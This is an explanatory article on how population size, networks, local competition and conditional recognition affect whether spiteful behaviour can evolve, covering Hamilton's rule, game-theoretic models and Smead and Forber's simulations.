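# How population structure can favour spite in evolutionary models

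## What spite is and how evolutionary models test it

In evolutionary biology, spite is behaviour that lowers the fitness of both the individual performing it and the recipient. Fitness is lifetime reproductive success, counted as offspring that survive to adulthood. Natural selection should remove spite, because individuals that harm themselves in order to harm others leave fewer offspring than individuals that do not, and it does so in large populations that mix at random. However, biologists and game theorists have found that spite can spread in models of small populations and in models with some contact networks or spatial arrangements. These findings complicate the common expectation that population structure helps cooperation.

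In all of these models, a spiteful actor loses a cost c in one interaction, and the recipient loses h, the harm.

### Four kinds of social behaviour

A social behaviour can help or harm the actor and help or harm the recipient, which gives four combinations.

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

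The British biologist William Hamilton (1964) drew the first version of this table in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*. He named only altruism and selfishness, and wrote "Counter-selected" in the cell where both sides lose. He added the term "spite" six years later. The label "mutual benefit" comes from West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, who also explain that gains and losses should be measured over a whole lifetime and in absolute terms. A behaviour benefits the actor only if it increases the actor's own number of surviving offspring, and doing better than its neighbours is not enough.

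Most behaviour that looks spiteful does not qualify as spite when its effects are counted over the actor's lifetime. Shortly before they pupate, larvae of the mosquito *Toxorhynchites* kill the other larvae around them without eating them. This protects the killer while it is a helpless pupa, because no larvae are left nearby to eat it. In *Spite*, Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001) list this among the cases that Hamilton classed as selfish, together with male bower birds that wreck their rivals' bowers. They add a dozen or so later claims of spite, from gulls to macaques, in which the actor probably benefits eventually.

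The evolutionary definition of spite depends only on how a behaviour affects survival and reproduction, which West and colleagues insist on keeping separate from the mechanism behind the behaviour. In ordinary speech, by contrast, spite is the wish to see someone else suffer. Under the evolutionary definition, a bacterium that bursts to release a toxin can be spiteful, while a man who ruins a rival out of hatred is selfish if he raises more children as a result.

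Deciding what to measure is harder. Many models track fecundity (the number of young produced) or the payoff in a game, and game theorists call a behaviour spiteful if it lowers the payoff of both parties. But lower fecundity or payoff does not always mean lower fitness. Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter (2006) point out in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism* that an actor may produce fewer young yet have more of them reach adulthood, because the harm it did reduced the competition. They would classify that as selfishness. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) argue in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* that selection for indiscriminate harm, which is inflicted regardless of who receives it, always works through this benefit to the actor.

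### Hamilton's rule with the signs reversed

Hamilton's account of altruism starts from the fact that an individual's genes also sit in other bodies. A gene that makes its carrier give up offspring can still spread if it adds enough offspring to others who carry copies of it. The condition, known as Hamilton's rule, is

RB − C > 0,

where C is the fitness cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient, and R is their relatedness, the genetic similarity between the two measured against a reference population. For spite, C equals c and B is negative, equal to −h. The rule then becomes −Rh > c, or

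R < −c/h.

Since c and h are both positive, relatedness (R) must be negative. For example, if the actor loses 1 and the recipient loses 4, R must be below −1/4.

In 1964 Hamilton treated relatedness as the expected fraction of genes that two individuals share through common ancestors, which cannot be negative. Foster and colleagues recount that he changed his mind after discussions with George Price, and then used Price's equation for evolutionary change to rederive his own rule. Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, explains that relatedness is properly a regression coefficient, the slope of the recipient's genetic value on the actor's, which can be negative. Relatedness is positive when the recipient carries the actor's genes more often than the population at large, and negative when it carries them less often. Every offspring that a negatively related recipient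 fails to leave raises the share of the actor's genes among the remaining offspring.

Foster and colleagues write the coefficient as

R = (p_R − p) / (p_A − p),

where the three frequencies are those of the spiteful gene among recipients (p_R), among actors (p_A) and in the whole population (p). Their example is the red fire ant, in which workers carrying one variant of a gene kill queens that lack it. In a simplified version every actor carries the gene and no victim does, so p_A is 1, p_R is 0, and R comes to −p/(1 − p). When a fifth of the population carries the gene, R is −0.25. When four fifths carry it, R is −4. Put into Hamilton's rule, this means that the gene spreads only once its frequency exceeds c/(c + h), a result Hamilton derived in 1971. With c = 1 and h = 4 the threshold is one in five. Below it the gene declines even though its carriers pick their victims perfectly, because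 a victim that lacks a rare gene is hardly different from the average member of the population. Spite of this kind is easy to sustain and hard to start.

Relatedness can also be negative simply because a population is small. In a population of N, an actor's average relatedness to everyone else is −1/(N − 1), provided the reference population includes the actor. Patel and colleagues class indiscriminate harm that selection favours on this basis as selfish, because the reduced competition leaves the actor with more surviving offspring. A strictly spiteful act reduces the actor's own reproduction, and selection can favour it only if it raises the actor's *inclusive fitness*, the sum of the actor's effects on its own and others' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Some authors have defined spite as an act that lowers the actor's inclusive fitness, but Foster and colleagues object that selection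 can never favour such an act.

Lehmann and colleagues show who gains from spite in a population of fixed size, where the effects of any act on everyone's fitness must add up to zero. Suppose two grey and two white adults have two young each, and only four of the eight young can survive. A grey adult gives up one of its young to destroy both young of a white adult. Three grey and two white young remain to compete for the four places, so the grey share has risen from 50 to 60 per cent. If the grey adult had instead given up one of its young to help the other grey adult raise five young rather than two, there would be six grey and four white young, and the grey share would also be 60 per cent. In a population of constant size, then, an act that is spiteful towards one class of individuals is altruistic towards another. In 1975 the biologist Edward O. Wilson described spite as harm that is favoured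 because a relative of the actor benefits from it, and later authors took this for a separate mechanism. In Lehmann and colleagues' analysis, it is Hamilton's mechanism described in terms of the beneficiary.

### The same condition for strategies in a game

Most network models track strategies rather than genes. The simplest relevant game is the *Prisoner's Delight*, in which the social choice is always better for the individual. Its name is a play on the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, where the antisocial choice is always better. Suppose two players start with 5 units each, and each can give up 1 to destroy 4 of the other's. The entries are the row player's payoffs.

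| | Partner is social | Partner is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| **Social** | 5 | 1 |
| **Spiteful** | 4 | 0 |

This is a version of the *donation game*, in which a player using one of the strategies gives up c of their own payoff to change their partner's by b. If b is positive, the act helps the partner, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever b exceeds c. If b is negative, the act harms the partner by h = −b. The table above uses b = −4 and c = 1, with 5 added to every entry so that no payoff is negative.

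A social player gets 1 more than a spiteful player would against the same partner. In a large well-mixed population, every individual is equally likely to meet every other. If a fraction x of the population is spiteful, social individuals average 5 − 4x and spiteful ones 4 − 4x. Both types lose 4x to spiteful partners, so they differ only by the 1 that spiteful individuals give up to cause harm. Spite therefore dies out whatever the value of x.

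Yet in a single meeting between the two types the spiteful player leaves with 4 and the social player with 1. Being spiteful costs 1 and puts the other player 3 behind. This relative advantage, h − c, does nothing under random mixing, but it begins to count when spiteful individuals mostly meet social ones. The technical term is assortment: positive when a strategy meets its own kind more often than random mixing would give, negative when it does so less often. Suppose that with probability r an individual is certain to meet the other strategy, and with probability 1 − r it meets someone at random. A spiteful individual does better than a social one by h − c in the first case and worse by c in the second, which on average comes to

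r(h − c) − (1 − r)c = rh − c.

Spite therefore spreads when r > c/h. This is Hamilton's condition, with the strength of negative assortment in place of negative relatedness. In the example, spite spreads only when r is above 1/4.

But a single number r does not show that every meeting has two sides. If one individual in a hundred is spiteful and everybody has one partner, at most one in ninety-nine of the social individuals can have a spiteful partner, however well the spiteful ones avoid each other. The spiteful individual gets 4 and the average social individual gets about 4.96. Even with perfect avoidance, spiteful individuals do better than social ones only when they exceed a fifth of the population, the same c/(c + h) threshold as in the fire-ant case. A rare spiteful strategy in a huge population therefore needs more than favourable pairing to succeed.

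One candidate is a change in who competes with whom. Under the replicator equation, the standard description of a very large population, a strategy grows when its payoff exceeds the population average, which rules out spite. In 2003, Morgan and Steiglitz proposed a different equation, in which success depends on local outcomes. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a strategy's growth under this equation as depending on its own payoff minus its partner's. In a mixed pair, the spiteful player now scores 4 − 1 = 3 and the social player −3, so spite has the advantage. An intermediate form of the equation subtracts only a fraction β of the partner's payoff. For the table above, spite becomes the better strategy once β exceeds 1/4, which is again c/h.

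### Finite populations, networks and local competition

Replicator equations describe populations so large that chance averages out. In a small population, a harmful trait can become dominant by chance and a useful one can die out, so modellers work with probabilities. The standard model is the *Moran process*, which McAvoy and Allen (2019) describe in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*. The population has a constant size N. At each step, one individual reproduces, with a chance proportional to its reproductive rate, and its offspring inherits its type and replaces a randomly chosen individual. In a population of ten, if a single mutant has a reproductive rate of 1.1 and everyone else has a rate of 1, the mutant has a chance of 1.1/10.1, or about 10.9 per cent, of being the next parent. Without new mutations, the whole population eventually becomes one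 type.

A mutant's *fixation probability* is the chance that its descendants eventually take over the whole population. If the mutation makes no difference to reproduction, this is 1/N, where N is the population size. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, say that selection favours one strategy over another when a single mutant of the first is more likely to take over a population of the second than the other way round. In a population of 100, spite could meet this modest standard by taking over 1.01 per cent of the time against 0.99 per cent for its rival, and a single spiteful mutant would still almost always disappear.

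Nearly all the exact results also assume *weak selection*, meaning that the game changes reproductive success only slightly. Allen and colleagues set an individual's reproductive rate at 1 + δ times its average payoff, with δ close to zero. At δ = 0.01, the payoffs of 5 and 4 in the table give rates of 1.05 and 1.04. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (2016) defends the assumption on the grounds that an individual has many traits, each of which contributes only a little to its fitness. Weak selection also makes the computation easier. Two strategies can occupy N places in 2^N arrangements, but McAvoy and Allen show that under weak selection the computation grows polynomially with N instead of exponentially. Allen and colleagues checked their weak-selection formula with simulations of cooperation on networks of 100 individuals. The formula worked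 well for fitness losses of up to 2.5 per cent, about the loss that one cooperative behaviour causes in yeast, but a trait that kills its bearer is far outside that range.

To represent structure, modellers use a network in which each individual occupies a vertex and edges mark who is whose neighbour. Neighbours play the game with each other, and offspring can move only along edges. A well-mixed population is the special case in which every vertex has an edge to every other. The *update rule* fixes the order of events:

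- Under *death-birth* updating, an individual chosen at random dies, and its neighbours compete for the vacant place in proportion to their reproductive rates.
- Under *birth-death* updating, a parent reproduces first, chosen from the whole population in proportion to reproductive rate, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.

The order of birth and death determines which individuals an actor benefits from harming. In the birth-death process, a prosperous neighbour is a direct threat because its offspring may replace the actor. In the death-birth process, deaths are random, and the actor competes to fill a vacancy against the dead individual's other neighbours, who are two steps away from the actor. Allen and colleagues summarise the effect of a given network and update rule with one critical ratio, (b/c)*. If this ratio is positive, the network favours cooperation when the benefit-to-cost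 ratio is above it. If it is negative, the network favours spite when the harm-to-cost ratio, h/c, exceeds its absolute value.

In network models, the structure of the network makes competition local, while models of populations divided into groups or patches represent how local competition is with a number, the *scale of competition*. *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Inglis, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) defines this as the share a of competition for resources that takes place within the patch where individuals interact; the rest takes place across the whole population. Gardner accordingly measures an individual's fitness as its own success divided by that of its average competitor, which is a weighted average of local and global success, with weights a and 1 − a.

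In the Prisoner's Delight, this removes the obstacle that a rare spiteful strategy faced. If a patch contains one spiteful and one social individual, in a very large population that is otherwise entirely social, the spiteful individual has a payoff of 4. The average payoff is 2.5 in its patch and 5 elsewhere. Its relative fitness is 4/5 if all competition is global, so spite declines, but 4/2.5, or 1.6, if all competition is local, so spite spreads. With these payoffs, a single spiteful mutant has the advantage when a, the proportion of the competition it faces that comes from its own patch, exceeds 0.4. The general threshold is 2c/(c + h).

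## Small mixed populations

Local competition helps a spiteful individual because its victims are a noticeable share of its competitors. The same is true in a very small population that mixes at random. Hamilton made this argument in 1970, in the paper that first showed how selection could favour spite. The argument does not require a network or individuals that can tell each other apart.

### Nobody meets themselves

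Suppose N individuals meet at random and k of them are spiteful. A social individual can run into any of the k. A spiteful individual can run into only k − 1 of them, because it cannot meet itself. Its chance of having a spiteful partner is therefore lower by 1/(N − 1), which saves it h/(N − 1) in harm on average. In return it pays c. The spiteful individuals do better than the social ones when

h > c(N − 1).

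The condition for spite to be favoured here does not depend on k, so it is the same for a lone spiteful mutant as for a spiteful majority. In the fire ant, by contrast, spite is favoured only once it is common enough.

Hamilton expressed the argument in terms of the average relatedness between an individual and the rest of the population, which is −1/(N − 1). Relatedness to all N members must average zero, and the individual's relatedness to itself is 1, so its relatedness to the others adds up to −1. Hamilton's rule then gives the same condition as before. The fire-ant formula, −p/(1 − p), also gives −1/(N − 1) for a gene with a single carrier, where p is 1/N.

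In a population of 5, relatedness to the others is −1/4, so the harm must exceed four times the cost for spite to be favoured. In a population of 100, relatedness is −1/99 and the harm must exceed 99 times the cost. In the Prisoner's Delight described earlier, with a cost of 1 and a harm of 4, spiteful and social individuals do equally well in a population of exactly five. A lone spiteful individual always gets 4. Each of the four social individuals gets 1 when it meets the spiteful one, a quarter of the time, and 5 otherwise, for an average of 4. In a population of four, the social average falls to 3.67 and spite has the advantage. In a population of 100, the social average is 4.96, well above the spiteful individual's 4.

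For selection to favour spite in a population of 100, an animal would thus have to destroy more than 99 of others' offspring for each of its own that it gave up. Hamilton thought spite would matter little in nature, and in 1971 he added a further reason, which *Signals and Spite in Fluctuating Populations* (Smead and Forber, 2019) quotes. He compared selection for spite in small populations to "a final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree". A population small and crowded enough for one member to do so much harm must already be in danger, he argued, and a strongly spiteful mutation would probably drive it extinct.

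### Populations that grow and shrink

Hamilton's condition treats population size, N, as fixed, but spite also changes N, because individuals that harm one another produce fewer young. Smead and Forber modelled this feedback in 2013. They found that unconditional spite can evolve in a mixed population of any finite size, provided the spiteful individual loses little enough fitness relative to the harm it does. They also found that spite can help to sustain itself, because it keeps the population small and small populations favour spite.

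The 2013 model was deterministic, so it left out the chance fluctuations that can drive a small population extinct and could not be used to test Hamilton's warning. In 2019 Smead and Forber therefore simulated populations in which individuals are born and die by chance. An individual's probability of reproducing in a given generation was its average payoff plus 0.1. Its probability of dying was N/ρ, where N is the population size and ρ is the carrying capacity. A spiteful act reduced the victim's payoff by 0.7 and the actor's by 0.01 to 0.05. Each run began with between one and ten individuals of each type and lasted 10,000 generations.

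At these rates, with a cost of 0.01 and a carrying capacity of 200, everyone in an entirely social population has a payoff of 0.71, and births balance deaths at about 162 individuals. In an entirely spiteful population everyone has a payoff of 0, and births balance deaths at about 20. Hamilton's condition favours spite when N is below h/c + 1, which is 71 here. Spite is therefore at a disadvantage in the social population and at an advantage in the spiteful one, so whichever behaviour is established tends to stay. At a cost of 0.05 the limit drops to 15, and spite is at a disadvantage even in an entirely spiteful population of 20.

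In the simulations, extinction was a serious threat only at carrying capacities of 50 and 100. At 50, a spiteful population hovers around five members, so a few more deaths than births will end it. At 200, with small costs, spite regularly took over and persisted without much danger of extinction. At 400, social behaviour usually won. Hamilton's warning was therefore right for the smallest populations, but spite can last in a narrow range just above them. Even there, spite must do harm many times greater than its cost, and it produces populations of a few dozen, far below what their environment could support.

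### A paradox about the benefits of cooperation

Forber and Smead (2014) also studied populations of fixed size. In *An Evolutionary Paradox for Prosocial Behavior*, they argue that larger benefits from cooperation can make cooperation less likely to evolve, even in a version of the Prisoner's Delight, a game where cooperating is always the better choice. They call the social type "prosocial", and the entries are again the row player's payoffs.

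| | Partner is prosocial | Partner is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosocial** | b | 1 |
| **Spiteful** | b − c | 1 − c |

In this table, b is the positive amount a prosocial partner provides. A spiteful individual loses c (a in Forber and Smead's notation) by withholding b. Its partner then gets 1 instead of b, so the harm h is b − 1.

With k spiteful individuals in a population of N, the average payoffs are

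prosocial: [b(N − k − 1) + k] / (N − 1)

spiteful: [b(N − k) + (k − 1)] / (N − 1) − c.

A spiteful individual has one more prosocial individual to meet than a prosocial individual has, and one fewer spiteful individual. Subtracting the first line from the second leaves (b − 1)/(N − 1) − c, so spite has the advantage when

b > c(N − 1) + 1.

This is Hamilton's condition with b − 1 in place of h. At a cost of 0.1, the benefit must exceed 3.4 in a population of 25 and 10.9 in a population of 100.

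In a population of one spiteful and 24 prosocial individuals, selection works against the spiteful one if b is 2, because it gets 1.9 while the others average 1.96. If b is 5, selection favours it, because it gets 4.9 while the others average 4.83. With the same b, individuals would earn 5 each if all were prosocial but only 0.9 each if all were spiteful. Raising the benefit therefore makes prosocial behaviour more valuable to the population but less able to spread, because withholding a larger benefit does more damage to others.

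The result depends on the cost staying fixed while the benefit grows. If withholding a benefit always cost a tenth of its value, the ratio of harm to cost would stay below 10 no matter how large b became. A population of 25 requires a ratio above 24, so spite would never gain the advantage. The paradox therefore applies when the cost of withholding a benefit stays low however much the benefit is worth to the recipient.

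Forber and Smead distinguish two ways in which a larger benefit helps spite. The *spite effect* is the one just described, in which spiteful individuals meet prosocial ones slightly more often than prosocial individuals do. In the *nearly neutral effect*, selection weakens. To isolate this second effect, Forber and Smead changed the payoff calculation so that individuals can also meet themselves. Both types then have the same chance of a prosocial partner, and the prosocial type is ahead by exactly c, whatever the value of b. As b rises, this lead shrinks relative to the payoffs. For example, a lead of 0.1 is 5 per cent of a payoff of 2 but only 0.5 per cent of a payoff of 20. Which type takes over therefore depends more on chance.

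Heydon's *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* (2023) summarises the simulations in which Forber and Smead compared the two effects. With both effects at work, spite took over a growing proportion of populations as the benefit b rose, especially in small populations, such as those of 25. With only the nearly neutral effect, spite took over less often at any given b, but its share still rose with b towards a limit of one half, which is the share that two equivalent behaviours would each achieve. So only the spite effect is selection in favour of spite. The nearly neutral effect also relies on the assumption that reproduction is proportional to payoff, so that a fixed loss matters less to an individual that already has a high payoff.

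### Replies to the paradox

The game assumes that the value of a prosocial partner does not depend on how many other individuals are prosocial. Ventura (2019), in *The evolution of cooperation in finite populations with synergistic payoffs*, lets the benefit vary with the number of prosocial individuals and fall when nearly the whole population is prosocial. Increasing the benefit then does not always help the uncooperative strategy, and Ventura uses this result to ask how far conclusions from evolutionary models hold when their assumptions change.

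Heydon keeps the benefit constant and adds a payoff that depends on the pair. In one model, two spiteful individuals that meet each lose an extra amount, say e, as they might if they fought. Spite then has the advantage when

b > c(N − 1) + 1 + e(k − 1),

where k is again the number of spiteful individuals. Heydon's numbers are for a population of 100 and a cost of 0.1. With no extra cost, spite is already ahead at a benefit of 14. With an extra cost of 1 it usually falls behind, and even a benefit of 26 helps it only while most of the population is prosocial. Heydon gives 80 prosocial individuals as an example, but by the formula there must be at least 84.

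The extra cost, however, does not make it harder for spite to invade, because a lone spiteful mutant has no other spiteful individual to fight. In that case k − 1 is zero and the threshold stays at 10.9. With a benefit of 26, selection would favour spite until there were about 16 spiteful individuals and oppose it above that number, so fighting among spiteful individuals leads to a mixture of the two types instead of a spiteful takeover.

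Heydon's other model gives two prosocial individuals an extra benefit d when they meet, as when two animals hunting together bring down larger prey. The condition for spite becomes

b > c(N − 1) + 1 + d(N − k − 1).

The protection is now reversed, because the extra benefit from hunting together helps maintain established cooperation but does little to get it started. With d equal to 1, a spiteful mutant among 99 prosocial individuals needs a benefit above 108.9 instead of 10.9. But a lone prosocial individual in a spiteful population has nobody to hunt with, so the threshold in that case is still 10.9.

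Heydon calls both models partial solutions, since a sufficiently large b still favours spite and the nearly neutral effect remains. This conclusion depends partly on holding d constant while b grows. If hunting in pairs always added a fixed percentage to the benefit, by the same formula just over 1 per cent would keep a spiteful mutant at a disadvantage in a population of 100, however large the benefit. The paradox is correct for the game Forber and Smead chose, but a small change to the payoffs can remove it in larger populations.

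### Whether indiscriminate harm is spite

Patel and colleagues accept that selection favours indiscriminate harm when h exceeds c(N − 1), but they class it as selfish. Their argument turns on what happens to the places that the harm leaves vacant. In a population of constant size, every offspring that fails to survive makes room for another. An act that costs the actor c and others h removes c + h offspring from the competition. If everyone has an equal chance of filling the vacant places, the actor's share of them is (c + h)/N. The actor gains overall when

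(c + h)/N > c,

which rearranges to h > c(N − 1). Hamilton's condition for spite is therefore also the condition under which the act pays for itself. In a population of five, let the actor lose 1 and the others lose 6 between them. Seven places become vacant and each individual fills 1.4 of them on average. The actor is ahead by 0.4, while the other four have lost 6 and regained 5.6. By Hamilton's own table, an act that benefits the actor and harms the others is selfish.

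Patel and colleagues trace the disagreement to two ways of dividing up the effects of an act. They distinguish the actor from the *primary recipients*, whom it harms, and the *secondary recipients*, who benefit from the reduced competition. With constant population size, the effects on all of them must add up to zero. Selection favours the act when

−C + B₁Q₁ + B₂Q₂ > 0,

where C is the cost to the actor, B₁ and B₂ are the effects on the primary and secondary recipients, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the probabilities that these recipients share the actor's genes.

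If the actor does not count as one of the secondary recipients, C includes everything that the act does to the actor's own reproduction. Because the effects sum to zero, B₂ equals C − B₁, and substituting this gives a version of Hamilton's rule:

−C + R₁B₁ > 0, with R₁ = (Q₁ − Q₂)/(1 − Q₂).

Relatedness now compares the actor's genetic similarity to the victims with its similarity to the bystanders. An actor that harms at random is equally similar to both, so R₁ is zero and the second term disappears. Selection can then favour the harm only if C is negative, meaning the actor benefits. For true spite, the actor must pick out victims that are genetically less similar to it than the bystanders are.

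Hamilton and many later authors instead count the whole population, including the actor, as secondary recipients. The relatedness of the victims is then −1/(N − 1), and the rule contains only the immediate cost c. The actor's share of the vacant places moves into the other term, where it looks like a benefit through relatives, although the actor itself receives it. The choice of reference population is a convention. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, which deals with large populations, measures relatedness against pairs of different individuals. Under that convention, a randomly chosen victim has a relatedness of zero even in a small population.

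### Oversized territories

In the late 1970s the biologist Verner, and later Knowlton and Parker, suggested that territorial animals might hold "super-territories", larger than they need, to spitefully exclude others. Patel and colleagues reanalysed Knowlton and Parker's model using both divisions.

The population has N members in total, divided into several local groups. Each individual inherits a strategy, which is the size of the territory it tries to claim. Each additional unit of territory reduces the number of young its owner can produce by an amount a (this a is unrelated to the scale of competition). It also takes resources from the other members of the group, so they produce fewer young as well. All the remaining young therefore face less competition for a territory in the next generation. After reproducing, the adults die, and a fraction m of the young move to a randomly chosen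 group.

Selection leads to a territory size of

1/(aN).

If each additional unit costs 0.05, individuals claim 2 units in a population of 10 and 0.2 in a population of 100. Both of Patel and colleagues' calculations give the same size that Parker and Knowlton found in 1980.

The interpretation differs. When the actor is treated separately, the victims are its neighbours and the bystanders are the members of other groups. The actor is always at least as similar to its neighbours as to members of other groups, so its relatedness to the victims cannot be negative and holding a large territory cannot be spiteful. When few young move away, neighbours are positively related, which would by itself restrain the actor, but their young also compete more with one another. These two effects cancel exactly, so the territory size does not depend on m.

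The same model appears to show spite when the actor is counted among the beneficiaries. If all the young disperse, the immediate fitness cost at equilibrium is aN/(N − 1), or about 0.053 when the population size N is 20 and a is 0.05. An apparently indirect benefit of the same size offsets this cost. Patel and colleagues show that this benefit is the advantage that the actor's own young gain from reduced competition. Someone who looked only at the two terms would conclude instead that the actor sacrifices offspring and recovers the loss through negative relatedness.

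### What the dispute changes

Both divisions predict the same direction of selection and the same territory size, so measuring whether harm spreads cannot show which is correct, and to that extent the dispute is about classification. D. B. Krupp, who studies the evolution of social behaviour, has proposed classifying an act by its primary effects alone, which would make the large territory spiteful because its owner produces fewer young. Patel and colleagues prefer total effects because these distinguish harm that requires the actor to discriminate from harm that does not.

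Biologists who claim to have found spite in Patel and colleagues' sense must show that the animals treat victims and bystanders differently. To explain indiscriminate harm, they need only show that the actor competes with few others. Male fig wasps, for example, fight over females inside a fig, and they fight much more intensely when there are fewer males. Some biologists have cited this as possible spite. If the males do not discriminate between relatives and others, Patel and colleagues would call it extreme selfishness, and their model predicts the rise in fighting. They add that very small populations tend to die out, so small groups with local competition are a better place to look for such behaviour.

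The dispute also clarifies why local competition has opposite effects on help and harm. Indiscriminate harm benefits everyone who competes for the vacant places, and the actor gets a larger share of that benefit when there are fewer competitors. Indiscriminate help adds competitors, and when competition is local, the actor's own young have to compete with them.

Game theorists who define spite by payoffs can accept all this and keep their terminology. Patel and colleagues' proof requires a constant population size, or at least a fixed number of places to compete for. Smead and Forber's fluctuating populations do not meet that condition exactly, but harm still reduces crowding in them and so lowers everyone's risk of death, including the actor's.

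### Harm aimed at others who are different

Patel and colleagues require the actor to discriminate, which makes true spite harder to achieve but harm far more effective. If ten individuals in a population of 100 carry a gene for spite and can spare one another, their relatedness to the remaining 90 is −10/90, or −1/9. The harm must then exceed nine times the cost instead of 99 times. Recognising family members is usually not enough. Foster and colleagues point out that non-relatives typically far outnumber identifiable relatives, so they are close to the population average, and relatedness to them is only slightly negative. Selection on this basis could still matter where harming many non-relatives barely reduces the actor's own fitness. Their example is an animal with a chronic infection, which has little reproduction left to lose and can infect many others.

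The formula −p/(1 − p) also implies that common and rare types should treat each other differently. If appearance reliably indicates the gene, members of a type that makes up nine tenths of the population have a relatedness of −9 to the rest, while the rare type's relatedness to the common one is only −1/9. Hamilton's rule would then allow the common type to harm the rare one even when it loses up to nine times as much as its victims. Krupp has modelled discrimination of this general kind, and Queen's University's *The science behind spite* reports that individuals with common and rare appearances may treat each other very differently in the model.

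Smead and Forber added aimed harm to their simulations of fluctuating populations. Their *conditional spite* strategy harms every type except its own. With the payoffs shifted so that none is negative, the game becomes:

| | Partner is social | Partner is spiteful | Partner is conditionally spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Social** | h + c | c | c |
| **Spiteful** | h | 0 | 0 |
| **Conditionally spiteful** | h | 0 | h + c |

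Two conditionally spiteful individuals do as well together as two social ones. Conditional spite therefore resists invasion once established, whether assortment is positive or negative. It also removes most of the danger of extinction, because members of a population with only this strategy do not harm each other and reproduce at the full rate.

Conditional spite still has difficulty spreading when it is rare. In a large population of social individuals, a rare conditionally spiteful one loses c at almost every meeting because it seldom meets its own kind. The payoffs in the table imply that conditional spite has the advantage only when its frequency exceeds c/(c + h), the same threshold as in the fire ant. If the harm h is 0.7 and c is 0.1, the threshold is one individual in eight.

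The simulations are consistent with this. When each run began with one to ten individuals of every type, conditional spite was often above the threshold from the start. At a harm of 0.7 and costs of 0.01 to 0.05, it came to predominate (make up more than 80 per cent of the population) in at least 89.1 per cent of runs. Even with a harm of 0.3, a cost of 0.1 and a carrying capacity of 400, it predominated in 79.7 per cent of runs after 100,000 generations. When conditional spite could arise only by mutation, it took much longer to predominate. With a harm of 0.7, a cost of 0.1 and a carrying capacity of 200, it predominated in 2.4 per cent of populations after 10,000 generations and in 61.7 per cent after a million.

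In these runs, conditionally spiteful individuals are assumed to recognise their own kind without error. Smead and Forber relax this assumption by letting each player send one of two signals before the game and choose its action according to the signal it receives. Conditionally spiteful individuals now spare those who send their own signal and harm those who send the other. Signals are not tied to behaviour, so a social individual can escape harm by sending the same signal as a conditionally spiteful one. The table sorts the eight strategies into four groups and gives each group's average share of the population over the first 100,000 generations, at a carrying capacity of 200.

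| Cost c | Always social | Conditional spite | Always spiteful | Harms own signal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 42% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0.05 | 37% | 62% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 51% | 35% | 4% |

In a population where everyone sends the same signal, conditionally spiteful and social individuals behave identically. Mutants that send the other signal put conditional spite at a slight disadvantage, since harming them costs c. In an infinite population, selection would therefore disfavour conditional spite. Smead and Forber found that in small populations, chance and the slight negative assortment outweighed this disadvantage, and the populations moved back and forth between the two strategies. At the lowest cost, unconditional spite also made up a third of the population on average. Extinction was again a danger, and all 1,000 simulated populations died out when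 the cost was 0.01 and the carrying capacity was 100.

When harm depends on who the other individual is, a larger population does not necessarily disfavour spite. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) models the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. When prejudice was strong, spiteful strategies became more common as the population grew from 10 to 20 to 100. When prejudice was weak, these strategies were almost absent at all three sizes.

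In *The Evolution of Spite, Recognition, and Morality* (2016), Forber and Smead connected conditional spite with the origin of punishment. Their 2019 simulations support part of that account by showing that a tendency to harm those who send a different signal can evolve without first serving to enforce cooperation. Smead and Forber suggest that such harm could act as a kind of proto-punishment that enforces group membership, and that it could later enforce particular behaviour in other games. Unlike punishment in the usual sense, which responds to what someone has done, the harm in these simulations falls on anyone with the wrong signal, including individuals that would have harmed nobody.

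## Regular lattices and groups

Random mixing is unusual in nature. Seeds fall close to the parent plant and many animals breed near their birthplace, so an individual's neighbours are often its relatives. Hamilton pointed out in 1964 that this could favour altruism, since even indiscriminate help would go mostly to kin. But, as in the model of oversized territories, relatives that live side by side also compete for the same places, so the extra young that a neighbour raises with help may displace the helper's own. Indiscriminate harm would likewise fall mostly on kin, but it could also free places for the young of the individual that inflicts it.

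### Taylor's cancellation

The mathematician Peter Taylor worked out how the two effects balance. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, considered an infinite population divided into patches, each with n breeding females. An altruistic female pays c and provides a benefit b, which all the females on her patch share equally, herself included. The females reproduce and die. Some of their young move to distant patches, and the young on each patch then compete for its n places. Taylor found that altruism spreads only if

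b/n > c,

that is, only if the female's own share of the benefit exceeds her cost. The proportion of young that move away does not matter.

With four females on each patch, a female's average relatedness to the young born there is 0.31 if half the young stay and 0.64 if nine tenths stay. In both cases, altruism spreads in Taylor's model only if its benefit exceeds four times its cost. The doubling of relatedness would make altruism much easier to evolve if there were no local competition, but the extra young displace more relatives when fewer young leave. If the female causes harm instead, the benefit is negative and the condition can never hold, so indiscriminate harm does not spread at any rate of movement.

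*Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment*, Taylor's second paper of that year, extends the result to an infinite lattice with one plant at each point. Taylor distinguishes *genetic closeness*, how far a neighbour's genes match the actor's, from *competitive closeness*, how far the neighbour's offspring compete with offspring that carry the actor's genes. When all sites are alike and always full, the two balance exactly. Selection then depends only on an act's effect on the actor, so plants should compete with related neighbours as fiercely as with strangers. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) expresses the same idea through Hamilton's rule, which remains correct if relatedness is measured against local competitors instead of the whole population. Neighbours in Taylor's models are unrelated by that measure.

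### The two steps of a life cycle

In Taylor's models all adults die at once. When they die one at a time, as in the Moran process, the balance depends on which part of the life cycle the behaviour affects. Débarre, Hauert and Doebeli (2014), in *Social evolution in structured populations*, developed a framework that covers both possibilities.

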